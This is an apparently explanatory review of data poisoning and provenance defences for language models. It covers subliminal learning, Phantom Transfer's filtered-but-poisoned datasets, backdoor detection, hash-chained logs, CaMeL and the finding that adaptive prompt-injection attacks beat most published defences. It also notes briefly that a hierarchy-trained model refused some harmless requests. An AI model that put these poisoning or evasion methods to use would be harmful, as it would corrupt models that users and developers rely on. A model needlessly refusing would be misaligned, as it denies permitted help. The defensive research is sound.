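For example, suppose a robot estimates how much detergent people want, measured as a difference from the honest average. It moves its estimate θ a fraction η of the way towards each new request z, so θ′ = (1 − η)θ + ηz. If harm is the amount by which the estimate is too high, choosing V(θ) = θ/η makes everything cancel except εz. If 2% of requests are poisoned and none can be more than 50 millilitres above the honest average, the estimate will be at most 1 millilitre too high on average, whenever the attacker sends the false requests.

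Both numbers in that calculation are assumptions. An attacker with more accounts raises ε, and without a limit on requests there is no bound. In the calculation, each data point is also poisoned with the same probability, so the attacker can't save up lies and use them all on one day. The bound is on a long-run average, so the estimate can be much worse for short periods.

Bose and colleagues derived usable certificates for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, which separate two categories with a straight boundary. They also used the certificates to choose a learner's settings, by minimizing its expected error on clean data plus the certified harm multiplied by a chosen factor. A larger factor gives better protection but worse ordinary performance. Nobody can yet calculate such a certificate for a large language model, and the team left other kinds of learner to future work.

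### Raters who want to sway the result

A rater doesn't have to be malicious to misreport. The fifth detergent owner had a sincere preference and exaggerated it to get more influence. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they prefer by misreporting what they want.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that two recent methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, one rater disagrees with everyone else and claims to care strongly about a feature of the answers that actually matters to nobody. That exaggeration gives the rater enough influence to change how the system handles the features that do matter.

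They then prove that full protection can greatly reduce welfare, meaning how well the result satisfies the raters on average. With k raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare. For ten raters that is a tenth, and collecting more ratings doesn't help. The loss is in satisfaction, not in how accurately the method learns each person's preferences.

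The proof treats preference learning as an election in which the raters are the voters. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule fails badly when all the other raters want the opposite, and the second when everyone dislikes both options.

These worst cases don't arise if we assume the developer can adjust each feature of the chatbot's answers separately, for example making them longer without making them less polite. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method estimates how much each rater values each feature and takes the median for every feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. As with the detergent, exaggerating doesn't move the median any closer to what the rater wants.

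Some incentive to lie remains because the estimates are uncertain. The limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, so making four times as many comparisons halves it. The limit on lost welfare has one part that falls as the number of raters grows and another that rises. To keep the second part from growing when the number of raters doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons. Both limits also depend on how well each rater's comparisons cover the things the chatbot might do. A paid rater might make enough comparisons, but an ordinary user who occasionally clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down wouldn't.

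Strategyproofness gives people a reason to report what they really want, even if what they want is bad. A rater who prefers a chatbot that gives dangerous advice can truthfully say so. The median limits that rater's influence, as long as they have only one account.

### Whether models learn which sources to trust

So far, the developer has done the weighting. A language model might also learn for itself that some sources deserve more trust, much as a person learns to trust an encyclopedia more than an anonymous message board.

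Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with invented names for famous people. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on statements that a made-up name meant, say, Cleopatra or Socrates, and on questions and answers about the person behind each name. Every statement began with one of two random strings, representing two sources. Statements with the first string always matched the answers, and statements with the second never did.

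The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources, this time without any questions to show which were true. In tests, the model answered better about the new names that the reliable source had introduced. Nobody had told the model to trust that source, and both strings had initially been meaningless. The difference was small, but it persisted across 20 repetitions. It became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was greater in larger ones.

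An attacker could exploit the same habit by taking over a reliable source. In one variation, the first source was right 95% of the time and the second was wrong 95% of the time. The model absorbed the first source's false statements more than the second source's true ones, even though its training data included answers that contradicted them.

When the team asked the model directly who a made-up name referred to, it did better on statements from a third source it had never seen before than on those from the source that had always been right. That pattern didn't appear in their main test. They have no settled explanation, but suggest that training on the first set of statements changes how later updates affect the model. All their data was artificial.

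A later experiment on more realistic documents found little sign of such trust. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to believe false claims, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim they used 40,000 invented documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Crediting the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the belief somewhat, though this also made the documents more generic.

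The two experiments may be compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model on direct evidence that one source was right and the other wrong. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, so training on them didn't reward the model for telling good sources from bad. Sources on the open web contradict one another, but they rarely carry a label as clear as a fixed string at the start of every statement.

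### Labelling a document as false

A developer who knows that some documents are false could leave them in the training data with a warning attached. This might seem better than deleting them, because the model would learn both what they claim and that the claims are false.

The evidence so far is limited and discouraging. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested a related idea on a small scale by training a model on statements that a made-up name "is" or "isn't" a certain person. The model distinguished the two kinds of statement when asked who the name referred to, but not when asked about details such as the country where the person had lived. A model can therefore learn the denial as a fact about the name and still connect the name with the person's life.

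One likely reason is that training on text teaches a model to predict words, and a false document contains the same words with or without a warning. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main experiment, the model learned to predict statements from both sources equally well, so the training score did not show that it relied on one source more than the other.

Warning a model after training doesn't help much either. When Slocum and colleagues told a trained model that it had just learned something false and should rely on common sense, its belief in most of the claims fell only slightly. The warning worked better on claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

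The form of the warning may matter. gabeorosan, a user of the online forum LessWrong, ran informal fine-tuning tests prompted by a paper called *Negation Neglect*. Stating plainly that the document was false had little effect, but crediting the text to a known fiction author, or adding a denial from a credible expert, lowered the model's belief significantly. Training data presumably includes many novels and expert rebuttals, but few documents that open with a statement that they are false. These are one person's unreviewed experiments, so they suggest a direction for research more than a remedy. For now, deleting a document known to be false is safer than labelling it.

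### Judging motives and sources while reading

A model that reads a document while answering has an advantage over one that trains on it, because it can consider who wrote the document and why before using it. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this.

They compared the models with a formula for how a speaker chooses what to recommend. The speaker tries to maximise

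w × the listener's benefit + (1 − w) × the speaker's own benefit,

where w measures how much the speaker cares about the listener. At w = 1, a recommendation is good evidence of quality. At w = 0, the speaker recommends whatever pays best. A sensible listener works backwards from the recommendation, taking account of both w and the payment. This resembles the robot that estimates β for each person, but here the listener also knows something about what the speaker stands to gain.

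In short invented scenarios about money, property and medicine, Wu and colleagues varied how close the speaker was to the listener and the size of the payment, from nothing to $1,000. They asked each model how much it trusted the speaker, how attractive the payment was and how good it thought the product was. They then compared the last answer with what a formula predicted from the first two. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored lower, with OpenAI's o1 at about 0.7 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.33.

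The models' caution largely disappeared with real advertising. The team took the sponsored segments from 300 YouTube videos, hid the brand names and repeated the questions with three models. The correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to between 0.03 and 0.31. Models generally did better on short segments than on long ones, probably because the extra material distracted them.

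These correlations measure whether a model's judgments are consistent with one another, not whether it is right about the product. Some of the drop could come from models considering things the formula leaves out, such as whether the presenter knows the subject. Developers have since replaced every model in the study, so current ones may do better. But a skilled attacker would write something more like the advertisements than the short scenarios, with the motive hidden among a lot of ordinary detail.

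When two documents conflict, a model may also favor one because of the kind of source it names. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about an invented person, building or event. The models tended to prefer government agencies to newspapers, and both to individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, though an attacker can sometimes buy followers.

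Repetition could overturn this ranking, with models switching to a less credible source's claim when it appeared more than once. This is the simplest form of the Sybil problem, because the attacker only has to copy and paste. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned models to resist repetition, which reduced the effect by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources.

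Asking a model which sources it trusts is not a safe way to predict how it will act. The researchers compared models' stated preferences with their choices between conflicting tables in 195 cases, and the two were clearly opposed in 38 of them. Most models also chose an answer in most cases, even when they could reply that nobody could tell.

The researchers invented every source in that study to avoid the influence of real reputations, but the models still preferred claims from the agencies and newspapers to claims from ordinary people. An attacker could exploit this preference by putting a plausible newspaper name at the top of a page.

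## Tests of provenance checks: recording and verifying where data came from

Anyone can type a newspaper's name at the top of a page, so a developer who trusts the newspaper still has to verify that the page came from it. That requires records, which cost money and are often missing. Developers can't rely on reading the data instead, because some poisoned data looks ordinary even to a reader who knows what to look for.

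### Poison with nothing to find

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. One language model, the teacher, has a trait such as a love of cats. It writes lists of three-digit numbers, and a program discards any list that contains anything else. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists. The student then names the cat more often than it did before training when asked for its favourite animal.

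No reader could find a cat in those numbers, but the effect is fragile. In Cloud and colleagues' tests it nearly vanished when the teacher and the student were different models. Nief and colleagues found that it also depends on how the student trains. They used LoRA, a cheap method that freezes each table of weights W₀ in the model and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA,

where α sets the size of the correction and the rank r sets how many numbers B and A contain. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million numbers, while at rank 8 the correction has only 64,000. The trait passed on best at middling ranks and disappeared when the student could adjust all its weights. It also depended on the surrounding text. In one test, a student named the wolf 50% of the time under the standing instructions it had trained with, and 13% of the time without them. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its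 fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether LoRA also explains the effect in OpenAI's models.

A more worrying study, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026), replaced the numbers with ordinary requests and short answers. The attacker supplies a fine-tuning dataset, built from a public collection of 52,000 requests, to make the finished model favour a person, country or religion. A teacher model with that preference wrote the answers. The team then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it, which left innocuous material such as a temperature conversion.

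Students from several model families still picked up the preference. The table shows how often two of them named the target when asked for a favourite. Models trained on clean short answers almost never named it.

| Target | GPT-4.1, random 10% of data removed | GPT-4.1, data filtered by a judge | GPT-4.1, answers rewritten | GPT-4.1 mini, random 10% removed | GPT-4.1 mini, filtered by a judge | GPT-4.1 mini, answers rewritten |
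| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The judge was a language model that knew the target and how the attack worked. It still flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about as often as it wrongly flagged clean ones, yet it had caught every poisoned example in several older attacks. One reason is that the team had already used the same model to remove whatever it could recognise from the dataset. A real attacker with access to the developer's filter could do the same.

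Draganov and colleagues call the reductions in the table marginal. That description fits the judge, but rewriting the answers cut the average from 57% to 39% in the larger model and from 60% to 33% in the smaller one. Each figure is based on about 50 questions, so a ten-point difference in a single cell could be due to chance.

The attack also requires a large share of the dataset to be poisoned. Every example in these datasets came from the biased teacher, and when the team mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the poisoned share, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. For pretraining, Souly and colleagues found the reverse, that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share. One dishonest contributor among hundreds would therefore achieve little this way, but the supplier of a whole dataset could achieve a lot. A record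 of origin suits that threat because it covers the whole dataset, even when no single example looks wrong. To be useful, it would have to name both the model that wrote the answers and the company that sold them. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with checks on the data and the finished model, but they didn't test provenance.

The researchers did question the finished models. A second language model judged that something was wrong in every test of the poisoned models and in 30% of tests of a clean one. Questioning worked much less well against a version of the attack in which the preference appeared only with a trigger.

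### Filtering, rewriting and inspecting the model

How well a filter works depends heavily on whether the attacker tried to evade it. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality filter rejected every poisoned text, but those texts had not been written to look natural. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), the poison was 100 well-written, on-topic examples among 5,040 genuine ones. The researchers tried three detectors of unusual text and a language model that judges quality, and most configurations found none of the 100. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports that a common defence, discarding the examples a model fits worst, removed 48% of the poison when half the data was discarded, about as much as random removal would have.

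Rewriting training examples doesn't require finding the poisoned ones first. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite every example before fine-tuning, using similar examples from a harmless collection as a guide. They tested this against five known backdoors in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Defence | Average attack success rate | Total running time in one test |
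| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting, guided by harmless examples | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without examples | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| Altered training method (CROW) | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| Screening each word the finished model produces (CleanGen) | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

The models' average scores on seven tests of general ability stayed level or rose after rewriting. Rewriting also helped against poison without a trigger. When 2% of 5,000 examples were harmful, an 8-billion-parameter model obeyed 72% of dangerous requests, up from 2%, and rewriting brought this down to 33%.

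A third of the attacks still succeeded, which is a poor result for a security measure but a good one by the standards of this field. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that the harmless examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but the proof gives no minimum probability and assumes that the examples are harmless. The examples serve as a trusted reference, a small set of inputs known to be correct, so somebody has to know where they came from. The five backdoors also involved harmful answers, which give a rewriter something to remove, unlike the answers in *Phantom Transfer*. Graf and colleagues' tests showed that rewriting doesn't reliably remove a plausible falsehood either.

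A buyer of a ready-made model can't filter or rewrite its training data, so they have to inspect the model itself. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, funded a programme on this problem that began work in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's final results. The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is quick but loses accuracy as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It did better on larger models but needed much more computation.

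In one round, the best four detectors perfectly separated clean language models from poisoned ones whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less often, performance varied widely and in the worst case was roughly at chance. In the same comparison, detectors for an earlier set of smaller question-answering models performed almost as well on the weaker triggers. An attacker who can try many times doesn't need a reliable trigger, and may become harder to catch by settling for a weaker one.

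Detectors also raised false alarms over what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are shortcuts that models learn by accident, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem. The programme did not study models with more than 7 billion parameters in depth. The report's recommendations include sourcing data carefully and checking where models come from.

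### What a record of origin can prove

Suppose a cookery magazine sells a collection of 10,000 recipes to the company that makes the family's chatbot. A full set of provenance checks would work like this:

1. **Hashing.** The magazine runs the file through a hash function and publishes the result, which the company compares with the hash of its own copy. Changing one letter of one recipe would produce a completely different hash.
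2. **Signing.** An attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace the published hash too. The magazine therefore signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
3. **Logging.** When an editor corrects a recipe, the magazine adds an entry with the date, the editor and the new file's hash. Each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it.
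4. **Fixing a snapshot.** The company trains on one exact version and keeps it, along with a list of everything else that went into the model.
5. **Tracing.** If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, engineers look for the documents that could have taught it and find out who supplied them.
6. **Removing and retraining.** The company deletes that source and trains again from a version of the model that had never seen it.

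The chain in the third step is

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁),

where H is the hash function and hₙ is the hash of the nth entry. Altering entry 40 in a log of 1,000 changes every hash from the 40th onwards. The magazine itself could recalculate them all, however, so the log is good evidence against the magazine only if an outsider holds a copy of a recent hash.

Suppose a cook forgot to list the almonds in a cake recipe before the magazine first hashed it. The hash matches, the signature is valid and the log is complete. All three correctly show that the magazine published this recipe and that nobody has changed it since. If one in 200 of the magazine's recipes omits an allergen, a signed recipe still has a one in 200 chance of doing so. The signature does let the company apply the magazine's track record to this recipe, which it could not do for a page that merely bore the magazine's name. An attacker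 can also sign poisoned data with their own key, and the signature will be just as valid.

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), from Microsoft Research, extends hashes and signed records to the software that trains a model, the finished model and the test data. The test data needs protection because an attacker who can alter it can hide damage done elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues urge researchers to look for designs without a single root of trust, because if every check depends on one publisher or one key, whoever takes control of it can poison everything that relies on it.

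### Dropping sources that do harm

A record of where data came from can be used to filter the data before training, as well as to assign blame afterwards. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, used it as a filter and believed they were the first to do so. Their setting was a network of sensors, some of which an attacker controls.

An older method, Reject on Negative Impact, measures how much a model changes when one example is added to a trusted reference set. A single example among thousands usually changes the model too little to notice. Baracaldo and colleagues instead group the examples by origin, such as device, user account or software version. For each group, they train one model with it and one without it, and test both on the trusted reference set. If the model does better without the group, they drop the whole group.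 With 10,000 examples from 50 sensors, their method needs 50 comparisons, while the older one needs 10,000.

When they have no trusted reference, they split every group in half at random, train on one set of halves and test on the other. A dishonest sensor could also supply some of the test data, so when they judge a sensor, they leave its examples out of the test. They show why this is necessary with a small simulation, in which they generated 200 genuine points that a classifier should divide at about zero and added 30 false ones from a single source.

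| What they removed | Where the classifier drew the line | Accuracy before and after removal | Verdict on the source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The source's training data only | Moved from 2.84 to −0.20 | Fell from 82% to 78% | Keep it |
| Its training and test data | The same | Rose from 82% to 93% | Drop it |

The better classifier looked worse in the first row because it disagreed with the false points in the test.

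Baracaldo and colleagues report that, in simulations of two published attacks, their filter improved accuracy and outperformed a refined version of the older method. The conditions favoured the filter because no sensor sent a mix of clean and poisoned data, and the researchers assumed that nobody could forge the records or control every source.

A patient attacker could exploit those conditions. Suppose 20 sensors supply 500 examples each and an attacker has 300 false ones to place. If all 300 come from one sensor, most of its data is false and dropping it should improve the model. If the attacker can reach every sensor and puts 15 in each, dropping any one sensor removes 15 false examples and 485 genuine ones, which may well make the model worse, so the filter keeps them all. Online, the attacker could open 300 new accounts and send one false example from each, which brings back the weakness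 of testing examples one at a time. Grouping examples by something harder to obtain in bulk, such as a payment method, would make this more difficult.

The filter can pass a group that carries a backdoor. It drops a group when removing that group raises accuracy, but a backdoor hardly affects accuracy on inputs that lack the trigger, and the trusted reference won't contain a trigger that the developer doesn't know about.

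*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that the trusted reference data may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a developer with enough of it could train on it alone. An attacker who gets false examples into the reference data corrupts every decision that follows.

### Tracing a language model's answers

Nobody appears to have published a test of this filter on a large language model under attack. Training the model once for every source would take far too much computation, so researchers have looked for less demanding ways to trace an answer to the data behind it.

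In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 8 billion parameters to label their answers with the dataset they drew on. Each training example appeared in two forms, one ordinary and one with a debugging marker at the start and a tag for its source dataset at the end. When a developer later puts the marker before a question, the model adds a tag to its answer. The tags were right about 96% of the time across five datasets. A separate classifier with only about a billion parameters did slightly better, at 98% to 99%, but external tracing became unreliable when the team limited answers to a single letter.

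The datasets covered largely different subjects, including medical advice and hazardous knowledge, which makes them easier to tell apart than datasets on the same subject would be. The tests also measured diagnosis rather than resistance to an attacker, who would try to make poisoned data resemble somebody else's. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that the debugging marker is itself a backdoor trigger, so the developer has to keep it secret.

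The same models can refuse questions connected with a chosen dataset. They refused almost all of these questions and almost none connected with other datasets. Refusing them could be a stopgap until the developer retrains, but it also blocks the good answers learned from that dataset.

Another approach estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular answer. According to *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025), the straightforward version often fails on long answers and works better on short ones. *UTrace* (2024) is one of the methods that start from a known bad result and work back to whoever supplied the poison, including in systems where many parties train a model together without sharing their data. All these methods require somebody to notice a bad answer first.

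### Labels while an agent is running

Provenance can also protect an agent after training. A chatbot may read text from several sources, such as the father's request, the operator's standing instructions or a web page. A developer can label each piece of text with its origin and decide what the chatbot may do in response to text from that origin.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to rank instructions by source, putting the operator's above the user's, and the user's above any in a web page or a tool's output. The model resisted many more attacks, including kinds it had not trained on, and lost little ability, although it refused some harmless requests. But an attacker can search for words that make a model break a learned ranking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences against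 prompt injection and similar tricks. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

A stricter design enforces the labels outside the model. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe a system called CaMeL. Suppose the father asks his chatbot to find a cake recipe and add the ingredients to the shopping list. One model turns his request into a short program before the system opens any web page. A second model reads the page and picks out the ingredients, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks which values came from the page, and checks a set of rules before every action. If the page contains an instruction to save the website as a trusted source, the system doesn't carry it out, because the program has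 no such step.

This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as email and banking, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Someone also has to write the rules. If they are strict, the agent will keep asking for permission, and people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading.

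These labels stop an agent from following instructions on a page, but if the page leaves out the almonds, the agent's shopping list will too. The labels also have to be correct, and software that labels text by where it arrives would mislabel the prefilled prompts that Microsoft found. In persistent memory, the label needs to stay with the note so that the agent doesn't count the note and the blog it came from as two sources.

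### What guidance and law ask for

Official advice largely follows the steps in the recipe example. *AI Data Security* (May 2025) is voluntary joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It asks organisations to choose reliable sources, track provenance, verify hashes and sign every revision of their data. It also recommends keeping the data's history in a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite.

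The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST describes attacks and defences more than it prescribes practices. For data from the web, it suggests using published hashes, as Carlini and colleagues had proposed.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and of ready-made models used in training. For systems that keep learning in use, providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. The article does not name any techniques, such as hashes or signatures, and sets no maximum attack success rate. It covers only uses that the Act classes as high-risk, so it would not normally apply to a recipe chatbot.

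### Missing records, private raters and trusted insiders

For most web text, nobody kept the records that such guidance calls for. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the provenance of pretraining data "complex, layered, and opaque". A hash taken today can later prove that a page hasn't changed since then, but it can't prove who wrote the page ten years ago. Copies are also a problem, because most of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media were on other people's pages.

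A developer could accept only documented sources. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, considers this promising but notes that good data is scarce and that a "trusted" source may not be trustworthy. Requiring documentation would also favour large publishers over individuals who write well but don't sign their work. Filters can have a similar effect. *TraceGuard* (2026) warns that they may remove more honest data from some sources than from others, which changes the mix of data a model learns from. It also warns that removing someone's data doesn't prove they meant harm.

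Good provenance records can invade human raters' privacy. To notice that one person runs five accounts, a developer needs to know something about who is behind them, and a history of someone's ratings may reveal their politics, health or religion. A log that nobody can alter also conflicts with a rater's request to erase personal data. One compromise is to log only a pseudonym and a hash, and keep names in a separate file that the developer can delete. But deleting a name also removes the means of connecting that rater with a new account.

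Insiders are the hardest case for a system built on credentials. Reese and colleagues note that people with legitimate access can plant triggers or poison datasets more easily than outsiders can. An employee who adds 50 false demonstrations to the robot's training library signs them with a valid key, so they pass every check. Requiring a second person to approve each change would force the employee to deceive or recruit a colleague. If the company discovers the poison later, it can use the log to see whose key approved it and what else that key approved. It can also retrain from an earlier snapshot if it kept one.
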